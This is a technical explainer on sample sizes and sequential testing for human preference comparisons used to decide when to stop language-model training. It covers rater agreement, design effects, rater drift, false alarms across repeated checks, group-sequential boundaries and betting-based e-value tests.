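Two people who see the same pair of answers often choose differently. Whether this raises the number of comparisons needed depends on what the developers want to measure. If they want to know how often a randomly chosen person prefers the new checkpoint, disagreement doesn't raise the number, because the margin already includes it. If they believe that one answer in each pair is better and that raters sometimes pick the wrong one, rating errors hide part of any drop in quality. At typical agreement rates, the check then needs about twice as many comparisons. In both cases, the number rises when a few raters supply most of the comparisons or when several ratings share a prompt.

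### Disagreement that the margin already includes

A win rate of 45% can come from differences between prompts or from disagreement between raters. At one extreme, all raters agree on every prompt, and the new checkpoint gives the better answer on 45% of prompts. At the other, raters split 45 to 55 on every prompt, so two raters agree only 50.5% of the time. If each comparison uses a new prompt and a new rater, each is a win with probability 45% in both cases, so 618 comparisons give 80% power.

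A margin measured from people's choices therefore already includes their disagreement and should not be corrected for it again. This applies to Lee's margins from Chatbot Arena and to the win rates in the earlier sample-size tables. A second correction can greatly inflate the required sample size. If raters split 45 to 55 on every prompt, the formula derived below would raise it from 618 to 61,800.

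A stop signal is meant to detect whether people like the model less, so its natural target is how often they prefer the new checkpoint. But some evaluations use a standard other than the raters' own tastes. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired labelers because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves, so a labeler who departed from that judgment was making an error.

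### How rating errors shrink the margin

Suppose each pair has a correct answer, and each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability ε. The new checkpoint wins a comparison if its answer is better and the rater is right, or if its answer is worse and the rater is wrong. If its answer is better on a share 1/2 − δ of prompts, its observed win rate is

(1/2 − δ)(1 − ε) + (1/2 + δ)ε = 1/2 − δ(1 − 2ε)

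Rater errors multiply the margin by 1 − 2ε. The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

Nobody observes ε directly, but the agreement rate a reveals it. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a = (1 − ε)² + ε², which gives 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)²

Rater error multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1/(2a − 1), where a is the rate at which two raters agree. If raters agree 73% of the time, each makes an error about 16% of the time. A drop in the true win rate to 45% then appears as a drop to 46.6%, and detecting it takes about 1,340 comparisons instead of 618.

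### How often raters agree

The best-documented agreement rates come from early work at OpenAI. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on summaries from one of their models, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, excluding comparisons in which either person was indifferent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that its training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the project's screening test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so screening does not explain the high agreement.

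Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared its researchers' choices with those of crowdworkers on 320 samples. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) puts agreement among Anthropic's annotators at 63%. That figure may actually describe agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. If so, it reflects a difference in standards as well as random error.

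| Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate | Inflation factor | Comparisons for a true margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers with researchers (Stiennon and colleagues) | 77% | 1.9 | 1,140 |
| Researchers with each other (Stiennon and colleagues) | 73% | 2.2 | 1,340 |
| Researchers with each other, hardest pairs (Stiennon and colleagues) | about 65% | 3.3 | 2,060 |
| Anthropic's annotators (Lodoen and Orchard) | 63% | 3.8 | 2,380 |

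The hardest pairs are probably the best guide for a stop signal, because each consisted of two summaries from a single reinforcement learning policy, and neighbouring checkpoints also write similar answers. The factor is sensitive to small errors in the agreement rate. The 73% figure has a standard error of 4 points, and moving it by that much changes the factor from 2.2 to 1.9 or 2.6. All these rates are more than four years old, and raters may find the longer, better answers of current models harder to compare.

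In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, two crowdworkers and two experts rated each pair of answers on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. Jha treats a tie as a third label, so an expert who prefers one answer disagrees with an expert who calls the pair a tie. The experts still disagreed less often than two people choosing among three labels at random, who would disagree about 67% of the time. The inflation formula applies only to two choices and would give a negative value for an agreement rate of 49.9%.

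Jha also counted how often experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners, which is more relevant to a stop signal. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These pairs are easier to judge than the rest, so Jha treats the figure as a minimum.

People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, chosen to differ substantially, and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be 10 points higher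 or lower.

### Where the inflation formula fails

The formula treats all disagreement as error, but much of it is a matter of taste, such as preferring the shorter of two sound answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why raters disagreed in MultiPref and a similar dataset, HelpSteer2. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs had clearly conflicting ratings. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Factual mistakes and other errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

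The researchers inferred these causes by reading the answers, and a difference in length does not prove that length decided anyone's choice. The participants who changed their minds after three days had the same or nearly the same tastes both times, which suggests that random error also matters. To correct for random error without treating differences in taste as error, a team could have raters repeat some comparisons and use the rate at which they agree with themselves in the formula. If raters agree with each other 65% of the time but with themselves 80% of the time, the factor falls from 3.3 to 1.7.

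Differences in difficulty between pairs cause the opposite problem. Suppose raters judge half of the pairs perfectly and guess on the other half. They agree 75% of the time, so the formula predicts that the number of comparisons will double. But the guesses cut the margin in half, so the number quadruples. The formula always underestimates this number when error rates vary from pair to pair, provided errors hurt both checkpoints equally. Leaving out ties, as Stiennon and colleagues did, also raises the measured agreement rate by removing many of the closest pairs. Raters who share a bias can also agree on the wrong answer.

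The factor of 1/(2a − 1) is best for rough planning when there is an outside standard of quality. It is a poor correction for a margin that already comes from people's choices.

### When ratings are not independent

So far, we have assumed that each comparison has its own prompt and its own rater. Real checks use a limited panel, and each rater judges many pairs. The results then vary with the prompt, because some prompts favor the new checkpoint whoever judges them, and with the rater, because some raters like its style whatever the prompt. The remaining variation is noise, such as a lapse of attention or one person's reaction to one answer.

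With N prompts, K ratings of each prompt, and R raters who do equal shares of the work, the variance of the observed win rate is approximately

σ²_prompt / N + σ²_rater / R + σ²_noise / (NK)

Near a 50% win rate, the three σ² terms add up to 1/4, the variance of a coin flip. Extra ratings from the same people shrink the noise term but not the rater term.

Statisticians summarize the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance and therefore the number of comparisons needed:

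1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of ratings in each group, and ρ is the correlation between two ratings in the same group. A group can be all the ratings by one person or all the ratings of one prompt.

Suppose the new checkpoint's win rate varies across raters with a standard deviation of 7 points, because some people like its style more than others do. The correlation between judgments by the same rater is the variance of these win rates divided by 1/4, or about 0.02. If each rater judges 50 pairs, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 618 to about 1,220.

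That calculation assumes the team hires more raters as the number of comparisons grows. With a fixed panel, each rater judges more comparisons, so the design effect rises.

| Raters on the panel | Comparisons needed instead of 618 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 690 |
| 40 | 880 |
| 20 | 1,590 |
| 12 or fewer | No number is enough |

Twelve people are too few because their average taste may differ from that of the wider population. The standard error of that average is about 2 points, as large as the sampling error of 618 independent comparisons, and more ratings from the same twelve people cannot reduce it. This matters only if the developers want to generalize beyond the panel. If they treat a trained group of reviewers as the standard, the group's tastes are part of what they want to measure.

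An uneven workload increases the design effect. If 20 raters share 618 comparisons equally, the design effect at ρ = 0.02 is 1.6. If one rater does half the work and the others split the rest, it rises to 4.2. Many rating platforms let the fastest workers do as much as they like, so a team may need to limit how many comparisons each rater can do.

Repeated ratings of the same prompt are much more strongly correlated. Near a 50% win rate, the correlation between two people's ratings of one prompt is 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate, the same quantity as in the inflation formula. At 73% agreement it is 0.46, so collecting three ratings per prompt gives a design effect of 1.92. The check then needs about 1,190 ratings on 396 prompts, instead of one rating on each of 618 prompts. Higher agreement makes repeated ratings less useful because each extra rating adds less new information.

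Rankings create the same problem on a larger scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, all from one person and one prompt. The researchers found these comparisons so correlated that when they were shuffled together as separate examples, a reward model overfitted after a single pass. Counting them as 36 independent results would greatly overstate a check's power.

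### How little correlation it takes

Lee worked out an extreme case, in which all the judgments in a study belong to one group. If a study needs n₀ independent judgments, the number it needs with correlation ρ is

n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

The table shows the results for a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power.

| Correlation ρ | Median Chatbot Arena pair (margin 0.321) | Close pair (margin 0.05) |
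|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 1,051 |
| 0.0001 | 26 | 1,174 |
| 0.001 | 26 | Unattainable |
| 0.01 | 34 | Unattainable |

Lee also gives the unattainable cases as "over 10,000", but the formula has no solution there because n₀ρ is greater than 1. Even a correlation of 0.001 corresponds to a random shift of about 1.6 points in every judgment in a study, which a change in the instructions to raters could plausibly cause. Such a shift hardly matters when one model wins 82% of the time, but it can prevent a check from ever reliably detecting a 5-point drop.

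The single group is a worst case, and Lee found almost no sign of correlation within prompts in the Chatbot Arena votes. Allowing for this correlation changed the standard errors by less than 0.1% for nearly all model pairs. But over 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, so there were almost no repeated ratings. The result shows that using a new prompt for each vote avoids the problem, but it doesn't measure how strongly repeated ratings would be correlated. The test also grouped votes only by prompt, so it could not detect correlation among votes by the same person. That correlation is probably a bigger concern for a small hired panel than for a public website with many visitors.

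Lee's attempt to separate the sources of variance is limited because Chatbot Arena has only one vote per prompt. The median variance between prompts was 0.102 in Chatbot Arena and 0.066 in MT-Bench, while the variance within prompts was 0.000 in Chatbot Arena and 0.015 in MT-Bench. With one vote per prompt, the variance within a prompt has to be zero, and any difference between raters is counted as variance between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes on each question, which average out some of the rating noise, so part of its lower variance between prompts may come from averaging rather than from more consistent prompts. To separate the effects of prompts and raters, a team needs more than one rating on at least some prompts.

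### More prompts, or more ratings per prompt?

If the total number of ratings is fixed, only the prompt term in the variance of the average win rate depends on how the team divides them among prompts, and this term shrinks as the number of prompts grows. One rating per prompt is therefore best, unless prompts are expensive. At 73% agreement, a second rating of the same prompt is worthwhile only if a new prompt and its two answers cost more than 1.7 times as much as a rating. That could happen if specialists have to write the prompts, but rarely if the team samples them from user traffic.

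A majority vote of three labelers is worth less than three single ratings. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Under the equal-error model, that makes one majority vote worth about 1.5 single ratings, although it requires three. Even if raters are barely better than guessing, a majority of three is worth at most 2.25 single ratings.

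*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested the choice on real machine translation data. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems (including human translations), with three people rating each of 181 documents. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often a repeat study ranked the systems in the same order wherever the original had found a significant difference. For a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once was consistently more reliable than rating half as many documents twice. They did not test more than two ratings per document, and non-experts may make noisier judgments.

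Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that with a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reliable results than fewer. They simulated ratings of how toxic or offensive online comments were, made to resemble real ratings, and compared a model that matched the human ratings with a slightly distorted copy. Their main measure was the gap between a model's average score for each comment and the human average. Even with 1,000 comments, detecting the distortion took at least 25 ratings per comment.

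The two studies disagree mainly because they measure different things. Judging how closely a model matches human opinion on each comment requires a precise measure of that opinion, and a few ratings give only a rough estimate. A stop signal needs only one average over all prompts, so errors on individual prompts can cancel out. Homan and colleagues also tested a measure called Wins, the share of comments on which one model comes closer to the human average. For this measure, more comments with fewer ratings each worked better, because a small change in a score seldom changes which model wins. Wins is the study's closest measure to a win rate, though it is not the same as a human preference.

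Those simulations treated ratings of different comments as independent, as if each rater had judged only one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real datasets that identify each rater, including one of toxic comments in which the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When they kept each batch's raters together, the smallest budget that gave a significant result rose, as the design effect predicts, from 500 to 2,500 ratings, both for Wins and for simple accuracy. They tried only a few budgets, with none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

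Tracking raters also often raised the best number of ratings per item. On the toxic comments, it rose from 9 to 20 for the average-gap measure but stayed at 4 for Wins. Wins does not always favor more items, though, because its best number was 100 on DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations all rated for safety by the same 123 people. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, the results looked more like those for the toxic comments, which suggests that the size of the rater pool also affects the best number.

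Developers also need more ratings per prompt if they care about what most people prefer on each prompt. Suppose 55% of people prefer the new checkpoint on four-fifths of prompts, and only 20% prefer it on the rest. Its average win rate is 48%, which is below 50% and so indicates a decline. But a majority prefers it on 80% of prompts, which looks like a large improvement. One rating per prompt can estimate the 48% but not the 80%. The average seems the safer stop signal, because it reflects how large the majority against the new checkpoint is on the prompts where it does badly.

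A sensible compromise is to rate most prompts once and a small share more than once. Stiennon and colleagues did roughly this by sending most comparisons to a single labeler but drawing 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool. This design keeps most of the efficiency of single ratings and still lets the team estimate agreement and the correlation within prompts.

### When raters change between checks

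Raters can change during a training run that lasts for weeks, even if the model does not. Some leave, new ones join, and those who stay may grow stricter or tire of a style they once liked. Teams also cause some of the change themselves, as when Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers regular feedback, dismissed the weakest performers and made their procedures more rigorous as the project went on. These steps probably improved the ratings, but they also made early and late ratings harder to compare.

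In Jha, switching from expert to crowd ratings of the same answers changed six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Switching between two groups of crowdworkers would probably change them less.

A shift of this size is a serious problem for checks against a fixed reference. In the earlier example, a team uses 1,310 comparisons per checkpoint to detect a fall from 65% to 60.3%. The standard error of the difference between the two win rates is also 1.9 points. If the rater pool changes between checks and adds a random shift of the same size, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 12%. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the shift, and it makes the team more confident in a difference that comes from the raters.

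Lee found no general drift in Chatbot Arena. Margins from the first 50 votes on a pair of models had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the final margins. This is evidence against large changes, but an estimate from 50 votes has a standard error of about 7 points, and the rank correlation could be high even if every pair had shifted by a few points.

Keeping the same raters from check to check helps because their stable tastes cancel when the team subtracts one win rate from another. If half the panel stays, differences between raters add half as much variance to the change in win rate as they would with an entirely new panel. Riley and colleagues saw a similar benefit within a single study. In their English–German data, rankings were about twice as likely to hold up when one person rated every system's translation of a document as when the researchers assigned translations without that grouping.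 A permanent panel's particular tastes never average out, however, so some turnover is useful if the panel is small.

Teams can also repeat a set of anchor items, which are old pairs of answers that raters judge again at every check. Because the answers are the same each time, any difference beyond chance must come from the raters. But teams can detect only large shifts this way. If anchors make up 20% of a 618-comparison check, or about 120 items, and raters agree 73% of the time, a two-sided test with 80% power can detect a shift of about 13 points. Detecting a shift of 1.9 points would take nearly 6,000 anchors. A team can use 120 anchors to find out that a new group of raters has misunderstood the instructions, but using them to correct a win rate would usually add more error than it removed.

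Blind interleaving handles small shifts better. The team mixes answers from the old and new checkpoints in the same batch, in random order and without labels, so any change in the raters affects both. With a fixed reference, raters must judge the earlier checkpoint again at every check because the team can't reuse its old results. This raises the number of comparisons per check from 1,310 to 2,620, more than four times the 618 needed for a head-to-head check.

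A head-to-head comparison protects against changes in how strict raters are, because the same person judges both answers at the same moment. If raters become stricter, they are stricter with both checkpoints, and two equally good ones still split the wins evenly. A change in taste can still affect the result. If the new checkpoint writes longer answers and raters have grown tired of length, its win rate falls even though its answers would have won a month earlier. Repeating an old head-to-head comparison in which the checkpoints also differed in length would help show whether raters have changed, but detecting a shift of only a few points would take hundreds of ratings.

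## What happens to false alarms when a run is checked repeatedly?

False alarms accumulate over repeated checks. If a run's quality has levelled off but not fallen, ten independent checks with a 5% false alarm rate each will stop it about 40% of the time. Comparing each new checkpoint with the best score so far makes false alarms more common, and so does stopping after two declines in a row. Developers can bring the rate for the whole run back to 5% by making each check stricter. Stricter checks cost more, but developers can recover much of the extra cost by ending a check early when its result is already clear.

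### How the errors add up

A check with a 5% false alarm rate lets a flat run continue 95% of the time. The chance that the run continues through ten such checks is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and the chance for 20 checks is 36%. If the plateau never ends, the first false alarm comes after 20 checks on average.

A run that is still improving has far fewer false alarms, because the check stops it only when chance variation outweighs a real gain. The table is for the check with 618 comparisons, which stops the run at 288 wins or fewer.

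| True win rate of each new checkpoint | False alarms per check | Chance of a false alarm in ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 40% |
| 51% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 52% | 0.4% | 4% |

False alarms are therefore most common when they do the least harm. If the plateau is permanent, the team returns to an equally good checkpoint and saves the cost of further training. A false alarm does serious harm only if the run would have started improving again.

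*Early Stopping* (Prechelt, 1998) examined when to stop training small neural networks, using their error on examples held out of training. In one run, this error passed through 16 local minima before it began to rise for good at about epoch 400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The error was lowest at epoch 205, but stopping just after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have given up an improvement of only 1.1%. Stopping a language model's training early might give up more, so the harm depends on how much improvement the developers still expect.

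### Why the best earlier checkpoint looks better than it is

Suppose a run has produced ten equally good checkpoints, and people have compared each with a fixed reference 400 times. If the true win rate is 50%, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.5 points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard errors above their common mean, so the highest measured win rate exceeds the true rate by about 3.8 points on average.

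An eleventh checkpoint of the same quality scores on average 3.8 points lower than the best of the first ten, whose score was inflated by luck. If the developers apply an ordinary one-sided 5% test to the difference, they get a false alarm about 25% of the time. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bias to 1.9 points, but it also halves the difference needed to trigger an alarm, so the false alarm rate stays at about 25%.

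When the checkpoints really do differ, part of the top score's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. If the selection uses fresh data, the measured gain of the top candidate overstates its true gain by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal values as there are checkpoints (1.54 for ten). If the checkpoints are equally good, h² is zero and the formula gives the 3.8 points above. If half the variance is real, σ rises to 3.5 points and the overstatement is still 2.7 points.

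Promoting a checkpoint because it measured better causes a similar error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a candidate that is truly worse by one standard error. If it is accepted because it measured better, its score overstates its quality by 1.53 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 2.5 points, an accepted checkpoint that is truly 2.5 points worse would look about 1.3 points better on average. This is a reason to promote a checkpoint only when it measures clearly better.

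In a small real-world example from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B to Chatbot Arena without telling the site they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. On the site's scale, that 17-point gap corresponds to a head-to-head win rate of about 52.4%. The gap is unsurprising because it is well within the margins of error of roughly 20 points on each score, but anyone who published only the higher score would have gained from it.

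When several checkpoints are equally good, reusing the highest score as the standard for the next checkpoint causes harm, but choosing the checkpoint with that score does not. Fresh head-to-head comparisons between the chosen checkpoint and the next one avoid this problem. A team that prefers a fixed reference should measure the chosen checkpoint again and use only the new result as its baseline.

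### Why two declines in a row mean little

A popular rule stops training when the score has fallen at two successive checks. On a flat curve with independent noise, this rule stops the run within ten checks about 77% of the time, even though one bad result is not enough to trigger it.

The calculation depends only on the order of the scores. If quality is flat, three scores are equally likely to come in any of six orders, one of which has two declines in a row. Three checks therefore stop a flat run 17% of the time. Ten scores can come in 3,628,800 orders, and all but 822,041 of them contain two declines in a row, so ten checks stop a flat run 77% of the time.

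A team that collects 100,000 comparisons per check gets the same 77% as a team that collects 100, because the rule counts every decline, whatever its size. With 100,000 comparisons, two drops of a tenth of a point would end a run.

A rule that stops training after two successive declines isn't very sensitive to real declines. If the win rate against a reference falls by one percentage point per check and each check has 400 comparisons, any three successive scores show two declines about 30% of the time, compared with 17% when the win rate is flat. Requiring three successive declines reduces the chance of stopping a flat run within ten checks to 23%, but delays the signal by at least one check.

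Prechelt tested several rules of this type that stop training after a set number of successive increases in error, "independent of how large the increases actually are". In 59% of runs, the rule that waited for two increases found a solution as good as the best from any of the 14 rules tested. Waiting for eight increases raised this to 76% but made training about four times as long.

Those results don't carry over directly to human preferences. Prechelt measured error on the same held-out examples at every check, which cancels much of the sampling error, whereas fresh prompts and raters add new noise each time. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a false alarm rate of only 1.5% for the two-decline rule in simulated RLHF runs, but none of its healthy runs plateau before the end.

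Prechelt also tested rules that stop when the error exceeds its lowest value so far by a set percentage. These rules account for the size of the decline, but they compare against the best measured score, so with noisy human comparisons they would suffer from the selection bias described above.

### Dividing the error allowance across checks

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total error allowance by the number of checks. For a 5% chance of a false alarm in ten checks, each check gets 0.5%. The sum of the individual rates limits the total even if the checks are correlated. The stricter threshold then requires more comparisons for the same power:

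| Checks in the run | False alarm rate per check | Comparisons per check to detect 45% with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 618 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1,168 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1,331 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1,546 |

Most of the increase comes in the first ten checks, and going from 10 to 50 adds only about a third. If the team applies the stricter threshold but stays at 618 comparisons, power falls from 80% to 46%.

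Developers who expect overoptimization late in a run can give later checks a larger share of the 5% allowance. If they don't know how many checks there will be, they can set the share for check number k to 5% divided by k(k + 1). The first check then gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%. However, the tenth check gets only 0.045%, so late declines become hard to detect.

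A confirmation sample usually reduces the number of comparisons needed. When a check gives a signal, the team collects a fresh set of comparisons between the same two checkpoints and stops only if that set also gives a signal. If each sample has a false alarm rate of 7.1%, both will give a false signal only 0.5% of the time, the Bonferroni rate for ten checks. For 80% power overall, each sample needs about 740 comparisons. On a plateau, the second sample is rarely necessary, so the average is about 790 comparisons per check instead of 1,168. When quality has really dropped to 45%, the average rises to about 1,400, but only near the end of a run.

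The second sample has to be new, because pooling it with the first would reuse the unusual result that prompted the confirmation. A team could instead wait for a signal at two successive checks. With a 5% false alarm rate at each check, this stops a flat run within ten checks only about 2% of the time. Unlike the two-decline rule, it requires each drop to be significant on its own, but it adds a full interval of training to the detection delay.

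### Ending a check early

So far, each check has had a fixed number of comparisons, but the answer is often clear before all of them are collected. If the new checkpoint has lost 150 of the first 200 comparisons, there is little point in paying for 600 more.

Looking at the results as they arrive is also a form of repeated testing. With ten evenly spaced looks at an ordinary two-sided 5% test, the chance of at least one false signal is about 19%. This is lower than the 40% for ten independent checks because each look includes the data from earlier looks.

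The error rate can be much higher with more models and more checks. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times as results came in. Standard ranking methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. Repeated checking caused the high error rate, since the same methods produced errors in less than 4% of runs when the researchers checked only once, at a time chosen in advance.

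#### Group-sequential boundaries

Group-sequential tests, which are common in drug trials, use looks planned in advance and a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would need, so that the chance of a false alarm across all looks is 5%. Stuart Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time, which for five looks is 2.12 standard errors instead of the 1.645 for a single look. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold starts at 3.92 standard errors and falls to 1.75 by the last look.

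The table shows both methods applied to a fall from 50% to 45%, with a one-sided 5% false alarm rate and 90% power. A fixed check needs 856 comparisons to detect this fall at those rates.

| Look | Pocock: comparisons so far | Signal at or below | O'Brien–Fleming: comparisons so far | Signal at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 42.7% | 178 | 35.3% |
| 2 | 420 | 44.8% | 356 | 42.7% |
| 3 | 630 | 45.8% | 534 | 45.1% |
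| 4 | 840 | 46.3% | 712 | 46.3% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 46.7% | 890 | 47.1% |

Pocock's boundary makes early signals more likely. If the true win rate is 45%, it gives a signal at the first look 25% of the time, compared with 0.5% for O'Brien–Fleming. But its maximum sample size is 23% larger than that of a fixed check, compared with about 4% larger for O'Brien–Fleming. Pocock is therefore better for a team that wants to catch large drops quickly, while O'Brien–Fleming is better if the size of a check is tightly limited.

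Error-spending functions, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed in 1983, make the schedule more flexible. The function sets how much of the 5% false-alarm rate the test may use by the time a given share of the planned comparisons has arrived. Halfway through, the function that approximates Pocock's boundary allows 3.1 of the 5 percentage points, and the one that approximates O'Brien–Fleming allows about 0.6. The team can look whenever a batch of ratings comes back and calculate the threshold for that look, as long as the results so far do not influence when it looks.

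These boundaries save comparisons only when quality has dropped. A checkpoint as good as its opponent will go through all five looks about 95% of the time, and under Pocock's plan that takes more comparisons than a fixed check. Most checks in a healthy run are like this, so a stop signal also needs an opposite boundary, called a futility boundary, to end the check once a drop has become unlikely.

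In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to recorded scores of vision-language models. For pairs of models more than 2 points apart, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the evaluation. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark, and neighbouring checkpoints may well be that close. The method separated 76% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of about 1,200 examples, but it had the advantage of being able to continue to the full benchmark of about 14,400. Arviv and colleagues suggest using the same approach for human annotation but did not test it.

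When comparisons are correlated, the standard boundaries may be wrong. *Let Them Peek* (2026), a paper on online product experiments, sets its boundaries using about 100,000 simulated experiments that reproduce the correlations in real data. A training team could likewise simulate flat runs with its own number of checks, looks and raters, and tighten the thresholds until only 5% of those runs stop.

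#### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, is applied after every comparison and can stop in favor of either hypothesis. It uses the probability of the results under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. If the first hypothesis is that the new checkpoint wins 45% of comparisons and the second is that it wins 50%, each loss by the new checkpoint multiplies this ratio by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each win multiplies it by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9.

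For a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power, Wald's approximate thresholds are

- signal a drop when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18
- end the check without a signal when it falls to 0.10/0.95 = 0.105

After 500 comparisons, for example, 223 wins or fewer signal a drop, and 249 or more end the check without signaling one. If the number of wins is in between, the check continues with another comparison.

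Wald's test takes about 400 comparisons on average if the checkpoints are equally good, and about 475 if the true win rate is 45%. The fixed check needs 856 in both cases, so Wald's test saves roughly half. The average is highest, at around 650, when the true win rate is about 47.5%, midway between the two hypotheses. An individual check can take much longer than the average, and Wald's test has no built-in maximum, so a team would want to set one. Collecting ratings in large batches also reduces the saving, since the check can end only when a batch arrives.

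### Tests by betting

Tests by betting control false alarms without either a plan for the looks or a specific alternative such as 45%, one of which the methods above need. The developers start with one unit of imaginary money and, before each comparison, bet that the new checkpoint will lose. If it loses, they gain a fixed fraction of their current money, and if it wins, they lose the same fraction. On average, the money stays the same when the checkpoints are equally good, because the bets are fair, and shrinks when the new checkpoint is better.

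The amount of money measures the evidence of a drop. If there has been no drop, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the probability that they ever turn one unit into 20 is at most 1/20. Stopping at 20 therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however often the team looks and whatever its reason for ending the check. Statisticians call the amount at a chosen stopping time an e-value, and the changing amount over time an e-process.

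Here is a short run with bets of 10%:

| Results so far | Money |
|---|---|
| Loss | 1.10 |
| Loss, loss | 1.21 |
| Loss, loss, win | 1.09 |
| Loss, loss, win, loss | 1.20 |
| 45 wins in 100 | 1.65 |
| 135 wins in 300 | 4.5 |
| 270 wins in 600 | 20.2 |

At 600 comparisons, the money has passed 20, so the run stops. If the new checkpoint had won 300 of the 600, the money would have fallen to about 0.05.

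With bets of 10%, the calculation is the same as Wald's ratio for 45% against 50%. But if the money has reached 12 when the budget runs out, the team can buy another 200 comparisons and continue betting. Extending an ordinary fixed test in this way would raise its false alarm rate.

The size of the bet affects power. If the true win rate is 48%, betting 10% of the money is too much, and the money tends to shrink even though quality has dropped. Betting 4% would make it grow fastest. Since nobody knows the right size in advance, Khosravi and Huo divide the money equally among five gamblers who bet between 3% and 50%, and average their results.

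This freedom reduces the test's power. With a limit of 856 comparisons, the test with 10% bets detects a true win rate of 45% about 80% of the time, while a fixed check of the same size detects it 90% of the time. Kotawala found that a test valid at any time roughly doubled the threshold for calling two models different on a public leaderboard, which left one more of nine neighbouring pairs undecided.

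Ville's threshold may be stricter than a limited check needs, because it covers an endless series of comparisons. In the example with a limit of 856, the actual false alarm rate is about 4%. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, lowered the thresholds by 40–52% in one design by calculating them for a known maximum number of observations. The reduction was this large because the design was a drug trial with at most 31 patients per disease, in which a single response multiplied the evidence by five. It would be much smaller for a check with hundreds of comparisons.

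#### Betting in language-model evaluation

Several 2026 papers apply these tests to language models. In Khosravi and Huo's simulation of six equal models, the betting method made a false claim in 1.6% of runs, compared with 30% to 51% for the standard methods. They also applied it to recorded benchmark results for 395 models, dropping each model once it was certain whether it belonged in the top three. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, this took only 6.2% of the full evaluation because most models were far from the top three and easy to exclude. Among the 20 highest-scoring models, it took 31%, which is the better guide for checkpoints of similar quality.

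The closest application to a stop signal is in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies betting to human choices between pairs of answers as they arrive. Its method, SERPANT, also selects which models to compare next, focusing on those hardest to tell apart. However, it ranks a set of finished models, whereas a training run produces a new model at every check.

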